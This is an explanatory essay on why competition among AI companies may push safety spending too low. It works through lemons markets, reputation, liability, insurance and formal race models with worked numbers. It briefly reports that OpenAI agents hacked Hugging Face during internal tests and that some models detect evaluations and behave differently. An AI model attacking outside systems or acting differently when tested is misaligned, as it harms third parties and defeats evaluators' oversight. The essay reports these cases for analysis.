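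A shared threat gives companies a reason to check on each other, as American nuclear operators began to do after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It also gives them a reason to spend money reassuring the public or opposing regulation, which may be cheaper than safety work. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

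If outsiders could tell careful companies from careless ones, a failure would hurt the company at fault more and its rivals less, and each company would have a stronger reason to avoid failures. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's own teams had noticed early signs of the behaviour in late May. In September, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, told Axios that OpenAI still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, and that it was not the only company without one.

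## Why do customers, courts and regulators not close the gap?

Customers can leave a careless AI company, courts can award damages against it, and regulators can fine it or keep its product off the market. If these pressures worked perfectly, competition would make AI safer.

Suppose a bank can rent either of two equally capable AI systems. The first costs $100,000 a year, and its mistakes will cost the bank $5,000 a year on average. The second costs $90,000 because its developer skipped some safety work, but its mistakes will cost the bank $30,000. A bank that knows these figures chooses the first system, at a total of $105,000 rather than $120,000. If mistakes also hurt other people and the developer has to compensate them, its price will include that compensation. The careless developer must then improve its system or lose the customer.

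Askell and colleagues expect companies in such a market to invest as much in safety as is best for society. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces already make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They argue that all of these incentives appear weaker in AI.

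### What buyers can find out

The bank can choose well only if it knows how often each system fails. Suppose it knows that half the systems on sale come from careful developers and half from careless ones, but not which are which. It then expects $17,500 of mistakes from any system and won't pay extra for one from a careful developer. The careful developer, whose costs are $10,000 higher, has to cut its safety work or leave the market. Buyers are then right to expect $30,000 of mistakes from every system.

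*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a similar decline in the market for used cars, where sellers know more about the cars than buyers do. Owners of good cars are reluctant to sell at the price of an average one, so the average quality of the cars on sale drops and the price falls further.

AI buyers can read system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model and what they found, and test scores published by outside researchers. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. In one study it cites, models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their test scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models can also detect when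 they are being tested and behave differently.

Much of what a developer knows never reaches the buyer. Bengio and colleagues report that companies usually disclose little about their training data and that outsiders often can't see internal test results. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these differ in the risks they cover and what a company promises to do when a model becomes dangerous. A buyer therefore can't easily compare two companies' promises, let alone check whether either has kept them.

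The developer may not know how safe its system is either. Askell and colleagues point out that an overconfident company will underinvest in safety even if its customers care about it. Guarantees are also harder to offer for AI than for used cars. The owner of a good car can offer a guarantee that would be too expensive for the owner of a bad one, but a developer that can't measure its system's risks doesn't know what a guarantee would cost.

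### When a reputation is worth more than a shortcut

Buyers who can't judge a product beforehand may still learn from using it. If they do, a company that cuts its safety work saves money now but loses customers later. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows that the threat of losing customers can be enough to keep quality up, even if no court enforces the company's promises. For this to work, the profit the company would lose on future sales must be worth more than its one-time gain from cheating.

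Let a careful service cost *h* per customer per year and a careless one *l*, and let both sell at price *p*. Buyers discover any shortcut after a year and never return. Cutting corners saves the company *h* − *l* once. Staying careful earns it *p* − *h* in every later year, which is worth (*p* − *h*)/*r* today at an interest rate of *r*. Being careful therefore pays if

(*p* − *h*)/*r* ≥ *h* − *l*

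or, with the terms rearranged,

*p* ≥ *h* + *r*(*h* − *l*).

So the price must exceed *h*, the cost of careful work. If competition pushes the price down to *h*, the company has no future profit to lose and will cheat. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) describes the premium as also repaying the company for building its reputation, since new companies have to sell good products cheaply until buyers trust them.

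The premium buyers must pay for careful work depends on how soon they notice a shortcut. Shapiro's earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives formulas for slow and uncertain detection. Suppose careful work costs $100, careless work costs $80 and the interest rate is 10 percent.

| When buyers notice a shortcut | Profit per customer per year that keeps the company careful |
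|---|---|
| After one year | $2.00 |
| After five years | $12.21 |
| With a chance of one in ten each year | $20.00 |

A company that expects to lose half its remaining business to better products each year needs $24 even when buyers notice every shortcut after one year, because it has much less future profit to protect.

Reputation should give AI companies a fairly strong incentive to make their products reliable in everyday use. A business whose customer-service system invents refund rules will probably find out within weeks. Reputation works badly for rare disasters, because a company can leave out a safeguard for years before anything happens. If the first failure is a catastrophe, buyers learn that the safeguard was missing only after the harm is done.

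Frontier labs do have one strong reason to protect their reputations. Klein and Leffler show that a company has more to lose from a damaged reputation if it has spent money it can't recover by selling its assets. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab can sell its chips, but it needs customers to earn back most of what it spent on training.

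A legal minimum standard can support reputation. A rule that bans the worst shortcuts might raise the minimum cost of careless work to $90. Cheating would then save only $10, and every figure in the table would halve. The drawback, also noted in Shapiro's working paper, is that buyers who wanted the cheapest version can no longer get it.

### How price competition removes the reward

Extra profit keeps a company careful, but its rivals would like to compete that profit away. Earlier models mostly assumed that rivals couldn't. In Kranton's (2003) model, from *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, companies can cut prices to win customers from each other.

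In the first row of the table, every company charges $102 and makes $2 on each customer. A company with 100 customers considers charging $101 for one year. Buyers have no reason to distrust the offer, because a shortcut would save the company the same $20 per customer as before and cost it the same future profits. If the lower price attracts five customers who stay for good, the company earns $105 that year instead of $200. But the new customers will bring in $10 a year from then on, which is worth $100 today, so the company gains $5 overall.

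Its rivals can make the same calculation, so a price of $102 doesn't last. But at any lasting price below $102, being careful no longer pays. Buyers realize this and stop believing promises of quality. Kranton concludes that no stable outcome with high quality exists in this case. Buyers in the model already learn about every shortcut as soon as the period ends, so better information alone wouldn't solve the problem.

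This result holds only if the price cut wins enough customers who stay and does not make the company's sales more erratic, since a company with unusually many customers this year gains more by cheating them. AI customers switch readily, which makes a price war less attractive and may protect prices somewhat. But erratic sales also raise the profit per customer that companies need to stay careful. A company that might have twice its usual number of customers in a given year would need $4 per customer rather than $2.

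Price competition in AI is fierce, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they cut prices in September 2026. But the cost of running models may also have fallen, so the cuts don't prove that companies no longer gain from working carefully.

Kranton suggests that trade associations can help by setting standards and restraining competition, as medieval guilds did. This remedy is awkward because an association that can keep prices high enough to reward honest work can easily raise them further.

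### Harm to people who are not customers

Even a perfectly informed customer has little reason to pay to protect strangers. Askell and colleagues mention software that assesses accused people before trial, whose biases are more likely to harm the accused than the institutions that buy it. Likewise, the victim of the attack on Hugging Face was another company, while OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected.

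Liability law exists partly to make those who cause harm pay for it. According to Bengio and colleagues, people harmed by AI can seek compensation under existing law, but it is uncertain whether that law is adequate. A victim may have to trace the harm to a particular design choice without seeing how the company managed its risks. Responsibility may also be divided among the company that developed the model, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the user. AI agents that work with little human oversight add to the uncertainty.

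Uncertainty weakens the incentive even if victims sometimes win large sums. If a developer expects to pay for one in four of the harms it causes, it will treat a $100 million harm as a $25 million cost. For some harms, nobody may be able to sue. Askell and colleagues give the example of declining trust in online sources, which no single company causes, and they note that future generations can't penalize a company today.

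### Harm larger than the company can pay for

Courts can't collect more than a company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person would lose no more than if the harm were $30,000, so they have too little incentive to prevent it.

Suppose an AI company has $20 billion in assets and its system could cause a $100 billion disaster. A $70 million precaution would reduce the chance of disaster from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent, which is worth $300 million to society. Under *strict liability*, where a company pays for any harm it causes, the company still can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the precaution saves it only 0.3 percent of that, or $60 million. The company won't take the precaution because it costs $10 million more than it saves.

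Under a *negligence* rule, a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. Taking the precaution therefore frees it from liability altogether, which saves 0.4 percent of $20 billion, or $80 million, enough to make the precaution worthwhile. Shavell shows that the problem is generally less severe under negligence for this reason. But a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may release products that are too dangerous even when made with care. A court must also know what proper care is, and AI companies have few common standards for it to use.

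Insurance could help by covering harm beyond a company's own assets, but companies that can't pay for the worst accidents have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Governments can make liability insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't. Compulsory insurance may also keep some small companies with worthwhile products out of the market.

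In an example from Shavell's earlier article, an insurer can check that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device more easily than it can check how well the operators have been trained. Similarly, an insurer could confirm that an AI company monitors its agents, but would struggle to judge whether its tests were thorough, for the same reasons customers do. It could then neither reward good testing with a lower premium nor estimate the risk it was taking on. Askell and colleagues add that some harms may be too large for an insurer to cover.

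### Rules that arrive late

A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, which matters most for disasters whose damages no company could pay. But it needs to know what to require. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient, and that companies can move to countries with weaker rules.

AI also changes faster than legislation. Bengio and colleagues note that major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would together release about 38 more flagship models during a two-year legislative process. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when they answer questions, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than lawmakers expected.

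China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. These could also give customers and courts better evidence. In early 2026, however, most risk management at AI companies was still voluntary, and there was little evidence of how well it worked.

### When competition raises spending on safety

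When companies themselves suffer losses from accidents, competition can increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. If the chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

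The provider first chooses how much safety training to give its model and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *k* is the agency's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to the agency's work. A larger β means that accidents become rarer more quickly as the data grows, and *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training.

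In this model, agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Safer chatbots lower an agency's costs, which lets it take sales from its rivals. Part of the agency's gain is therefore its rivals' loss, which it doesn't take into account. With five agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the formulas imply a level of safety data about 53 percent above the level that maximizes industry profit.

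That spending is not necessarily too much for everyone else. With the same numbers, the agencies still spend less than would maximize the sum of profits and consumers' gains from trade, and they exceed that level only if there are at least eight of them. This measure also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

Adding competitors can also reduce safety. In this example, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's level of safety data by about 17 percent, because each sells less and so gains less from reducing its costs. If the number of agencies keeps growing, total safety eventually rises again, because the provider's training benefits all of them at once and so becomes more valuable.

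The provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. If it has the same bargaining power as each agency, charges a flat subscription and trains on data with ρ = 0.5, it collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. This holds as long as the agencies still do some training themselves. They make up the difference, but at a higher cost. Together they would gladly pay the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone, which Tsoy identifies as a collective-action problem.

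Making the provider liable doesn't necessarily improve safety. If a law merely moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. New liability raises spending on safety if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the added cost may shrink everyone's business so much that they spend less on safety.

Tsoy's results contradict the claim that competition always lowers safety, but they concern ordinary mistakes that harm the businesses using AI. Tsoy's economic model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that new technology doesn't drive any of these businesses out of the market. It also has no release dates, so a provider can't gain by selling an AI system before finishing its safety training.

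## How does a race push precautions below the level every racer would choose?

Release dates matter most when the first company to finish gets the prize. A company can then improve its chances by skipping precautions, and its rivals can respond by doing the same. Three models of such a race show how companies can end up in more danger than any of them would accept if they all had to choose the same level of caution.

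### When the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses its level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

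The number μ measures how much skill counts compared with haste. If μ is 1, dropping all precautions raises a team's score by as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. If μ is 5, dropping them adds only a fifth of what that rise in skill would add.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, *e* would mostly reflect how much business a company loses when a rival wins.

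Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams then all face the same decision, so we can look for a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Consider one team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and an equally careful rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

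*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take complete precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). When μ is 1, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team has less to lose by cutting precautions. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ whether it has one rival or four. But a team with four rivals probably won't win, so its missing precautions probably won't matter.

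None of the teams wants this outcome. If all took complete precautions, each would win just as often and there would be no disaster. With two teams and *e* equal to 1, each could expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. With five, each could expect 0.2 instead of 0.04.

Two teams that start at complete precautions can't stay there. The first does best by cutting its precautions to 0.82 even while the second's are still complete, so trust alone doesn't help, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The second team's best reply is 0.70, and further replies take them to 0.62, 0.57 and eventually 0.50. They stop there because winning becomes less attractive as the winner's AI becomes more likely to fail.

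### Does it help to know how good the rivals are?

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that each know their own skill *x* but nobody else's. Each team then chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams take the largest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If every team knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team wins. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team, so it takes fewer precautions when it has a close rival.

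For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own position nor their rival's, because a team that doesn't know whether it is behind has no special reason to gamble. When teams already know their own position, learning their rival's as well raises the risk in the second row and lowers it in the third. So even in this model, keeping rivals ignorant of each other isn't always safer.

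In the earlier model, the racer with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes that one assumption by letting luck affect the outcome. A lead of *d* gives the leader odds of exp(*md*) to 1, where *m* is called the *decisiveness* of the race. When *m* is 6, a racer with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. The earlier model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

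In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, two states that know each other's capabilities run a greater risk than two that know only their own if *m* is above 6, and a smaller risk if it is below. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions, though sharply only when a small lead nearly settles the race. As luck becomes more important, close rivals gain less by cutting precautions and quickly restore them. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a more decisive race is usually more dangerous, whatever the racers know.

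Customers switch AI models readily, so a small market lead may not decide who wins the race, but a small research lead could if it speeds up work on the next model. The effect of publishing capabilities may therefore depend on which kind of lead companies are competing for.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States, which had been in no great hurry, gave its delayed satellite programme priority and reached orbit within four months. With nuclear missiles, by contrast, the Soviet leadership exaggerated its arsenal, perhaps hoping the Americans would give up, but the Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. These cases show that the model's logic is plausible, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu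 and colleagues picked them to fit the model.

Adding teams can make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skimped on precautions. With μ equal to 5 and *e* equal to 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

In the examples so far, only the winner could cause a disaster, but an AI company that loses the race may also have trained a dangerous model. Emery-Xu and colleagues let safety depend partly on the loser. In the first example, two ignorant teams each chose precautions of 0.5. If safety depends equally on both teams, each chooses 0.25, and the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. They choose less because a team's precautions do half as much to protect its own victory but slow it down as much as before.

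### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides a limited stock of resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

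If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share of those resources goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of companies, winning the race has a negative expected value, yet all of them keep racing.

A company that leaves the race can't stop others from building AGI. Suppose a company gains $50 billion if it builds AGI safely and loses $100 billion in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent.

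| Who builds AGI | Company's expected result |
|---|---|
| The company | 0.6 × $50 billion − 0.4 × $100 billion = −$10 billion |
| A rival | −0.4 × $100 billion = −$40 billion |
| Nobody | $0 |

The company would like everyone to stop, but if it stops alone, it swaps some chance of losing $10 billion for a greater chance of losing $40 billion. In this example, winning is no longer worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one third. More competitors can raise the chance above that level by drawing resources away from safety.

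*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region", in which companies invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. A company's restraint protects it little if its rivals carry on, so the threat of a large shared catastrophe may not make everyone hold back in the way nuclear weapons are supposed to.

An article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this explains why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. They may also ask for regulation out of self-interest, since a common rule would ease the pressure to keep up. This behaviour is consistent under the model, but the model can't show that the warnings are sincere.

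In the model, if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, because they no longer need to spend as much on speed to keep their chances of winning. All of the companies can be better off. If rivals doubt the commitment, they have no reason to change. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project designed to put safety before speed could have a similar effect on private companies.

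Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of companies. Below that number, more resources can make the race safer, because companies spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the chance of catastrophe in an industry with few companies and lower it in one with many.

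### How much danger a lab accepts to save a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three frontier labs. The race covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate the engineering part of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, puts another 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. One lab wins a commercial prize at the end, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning. A disaster at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

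The model represents danger as a *hazard*, the chance per month of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1 percent a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 12 percent. This corresponds to an 11 percent probability of disaster, because a disaster can happen only once.

A slower race gives safety research more time. In Gan's scenario, an extra year of research reduces the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower race also exposes the labs to their existing models for more months, but this matters less in the scenario. Gan calls the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the *value of a month*, V.

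A lab that arrives one month earlier than its *N* − 1 equal rivals gains in two ways. It gets its money sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*, and it has a better chance of winning the prize. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against any one rival by exp(κ), where κ measures how strongly the market rewards an early arrival. A one-month lead therefore raises the lab's probability of winning by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*² from its starting value of 1/*N*.

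To compare this gain with the others, we multiply it by the prize Π and divide by the lab's total expected value, B + Π/*N*, where B is the lab's value without the prize. The result is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *N*B) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

Against these gains stands the added hazard. If every lab arrived a month earlier, cumulative hazard would rise by V. One lab alone accounts for only V/*N*. It is content with its speed when

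V/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

or, after multiplying by *N*,

V = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The right side is the lab's *hurdle*, the minimum reduction in cumulative hazard that another month of delay must bring for the lab to slow down. A common rule changes the calculation because it changes every lab's speed at once. One of the labs then wins the prize at any speed, and all the added hazard counts. The labs' joint profit is highest when V = *r*.

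With three labs, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The hurdle has three parts:

| Part of a racing lab's hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard the lab doesn't count | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.50 |
| Total | *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π | 8.25, or about 8.3 |

If one lab arrives a month later than the other two, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. Because the prize is worth three times the rest of the company, the lab loses about 2.5 percent of its expected value, plus 0.25 percent for the wait. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it brings the lab 2.75 percent more safety. Since the lab controls only a third of the hazard, V must be three times as large, or about 8.3 percent. Under a rule that applied to all three labs, 0.25 percent would be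 enough.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The difference between the two hurdles has large consequences in the scenario. Safety research stays at 5 percent of computing power in all the rows below.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
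| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Limiting research to 0.06 percent of computing power nearly stops it at first. But computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after 69 months that share is more than the labs' entire supply at the beginning. Smaller cuts have little effect for the same reason. Halving research's share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by only about four months.

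The labs would choose the common rule for their own benefit. Gan calculates it from their joint profits and leaves out consumers' gains from better AI and the harm a disaster would do to people outside the labs, so 69 months may not be the best length for the public.

More labs raise the hurdle, because each lab takes a smaller share of the hazard into account and has more rivals to take the prize from. These figures assume that an extra lab leaves total hazard unchanged if all the labs work at the same pace. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may do less research as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

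When labs are required to do more safety research, they offset part of the benefit by racing faster, because the research makes speed less dangerous. If every lab has to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the racing labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of disaster falls from 75 to 54 percent. Combining the same safety requirement with a common rule on capability research lowers it to 4 percent.

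### Is the prize to blame, or the uncounted hazard?

The contest makes up 7.5 of the 8.3 percent hurdle, or about nine tenths, but its share of the danger depends on which of the two causes one removes first.

If speed no longer affected who wins the prize, but each lab still counted only a third of the hazard, the probability of disaster would fall from 75 to 12 percent. That drop is 63 of the 69 percentage points separating the race from the common rule, or 91 percent. Making the labs count all the hazard would remove the remaining 6 points.

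If we start with the hazard instead, each lab counts all the danger its own research adds but still competes for the prize. Its hurdle drops to 2.75 percent (0.25 + 2.5), it uses 3.1 percent of its computing power for research, and the probability of disaster falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest afterwards lowers that probability by the last 27 percentage points, only 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

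The two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts a third of the hazard treats every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, as if it were three times as large. With either cause alone, the labs would do very little research. A policy aimed at one cause could therefore achieve much of what a policy aimed at both would, and adding up the causes' separate effects makes little sense.

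### One lab slows down, or every lab publishes

If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction if the rule bound all three. With milder restraint, one lab achieves a similar fraction of what all three would achieve together. If one lab cuts its share to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

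If the danger is close to this level, an 18-point reduction from one company's decision is still large. But the company gives up most of its chance of winning, while the other labs share the benefit. It also has to keep its commitment, even though a lab at the share set by the common rule would gain by speeding up again.

When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They become more likely to win, so they expect to have more already and care less about improving their odds further. But a smaller field also makes each month of lead matter more. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. By this rule, the rival always slows down when there are two labs, but with four, the prize must be worth more than eight times the rest of the company for rivals to slow down. The three labs in the scenario are exactly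 on the boundary, so a little restraint by one has no effect on the others. The response that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect from a credible commitment therefore looks less certain, particularly in an industry with many labs.

Gan's most unexpected result is that publication could end the race. If every lab published its findings about capabilities at once, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would speed up everyone, so a lab that did more research would bring its own arrival forward by only a third as much as before, and would add a third of the total hazard. Because it would compare the same fraction of both, as an industry acting together does, the condition becomes V = *r* again, and no authority would need to limit speed.

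Telling rivals how capable one's lab is can make a race more dangerous, because a lab that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to hurry. Sharing the findings themselves removes that reason, because the lab that receives them is no longer behind.

The result holds only if labs publish their findings completely and immediately. If a lab publishes after three months, it keeps a three-month lead, and the contest partly returns. Private research outside the shared frontier has the same effect. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without publishing their own. He treats the danger as loss of control over AI, but publication could increase the separate danger of deliberate misuse. Existing open-weight models don't meet the conditions, since a company can publish a model's weights while keeping the research behind it secret.

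The White House accord that several AI companies signed in September 2026 leaves each lab free to choose its research share, so in this model it doesn't slow the race.

### A scenario, not a forecast

Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent probability and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and forecasts about AI. Gan assumed the size of the prize, assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chose κ so that the model would produce that share.

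The 7.5 percent is therefore what remains of 8.3 percent after subtracting 0.75, and it doesn't measure how strongly the market rewards speed. But it does show that discounting and the uncounted hazard would be far too weak to make labs race that fast in such a dangerous scenario. Something else would have to push them, and the obvious candidate is a contest for the prize.

In a less dangerous scenario, where full speed carries a 25 percent probability of disaster, the hurdle at the same racing speed is 1.7 percent a month. A common rule still lowers the probability of disaster to about 4 percent, but the contest accounts for only 44 percent of the gap on average, so the uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause. If the probability of disaster at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. The calculation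 also fails for a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, although labs still race if κ keeps its original value.

The most important assumption may be that safety knowledge grows with time. If it didn't, a slower takeoff would only leave everyone exposed for longer, so racing labs wouldn't choose to slow down and a common rule wouldn't require them to. If safety research makes little progress until the most capable models exist, the benefit from delay would be much smaller than the move from 75 to 6 percent.

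### Which assumptions matter most

In all three models, companies choosing separately run more risk than they would choose together, and more competitors usually add to it. The reasons for the second result differ. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with many rivals is less likely to be the one whose haste affects the outcome. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more companies, while each new lab in Gan's model brings its own. The models' agreement despite these differences makes the result somewhat more convincing than any one of them would.

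How far a race lowers precautions depends heavily on what a company gets for being ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams without enmity take complete precautions, however many teams there are. Gan's labs still run a 12 percent risk instead of 6 percent when there is no contest, because every lab adds to the hazard, including the ones that don't win. Gan's assumption seems closer to present-day AI, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests and caused harm without the company having to win anything.

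The models also assume that precautions slow a company down. Some safety work doesn't, and companies in a race have less reason to cut that work.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make companies deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But companies can also wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments. The three models of a race leave out this reason to wait.

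Finally, each company chooses one level of speed or caution and keeps to it. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two companies can sometimes stop in time if they can watch each other and respond.

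## When will rivals hold back without being made to?

AI companies release one model after another, so they can respond to each other's choices, which they couldn't do in a one-shot race. If one company cuts its safety work, its rivals can speed up in return. The prospect of that response may keep all of them cautious without a regulator or an enforceable contract.

### How the next round disciplines this one

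In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each company gets 10 if both are cautious and 4 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 12 and the other gets 0. Suppose the companies play this game every month, and each stays cautious until the other rushes, then rushes forever. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*. A company that rushes first gains 2 that month, by getting 12 instead of 10, but loses 6 in every later month, when it gets 4 instead of 10.

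Let δ be the value today of a payoff next month, as a fraction of the same payoff now. The later losses are worth 6δ/(1 − δ) today, so caution pays if

6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which gives δ ≥ 1/4.

So even a fairly impatient company would hold back. But if each company expects the other to rush every month, rushing is still its best choice, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

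The calculation assumes that the rival notices within a month. If the rival takes *k* months to notice, the defector collects 12 in each of those months, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1/4.

| Months before the rival responds | Smallest δ that sustains caution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.89 |

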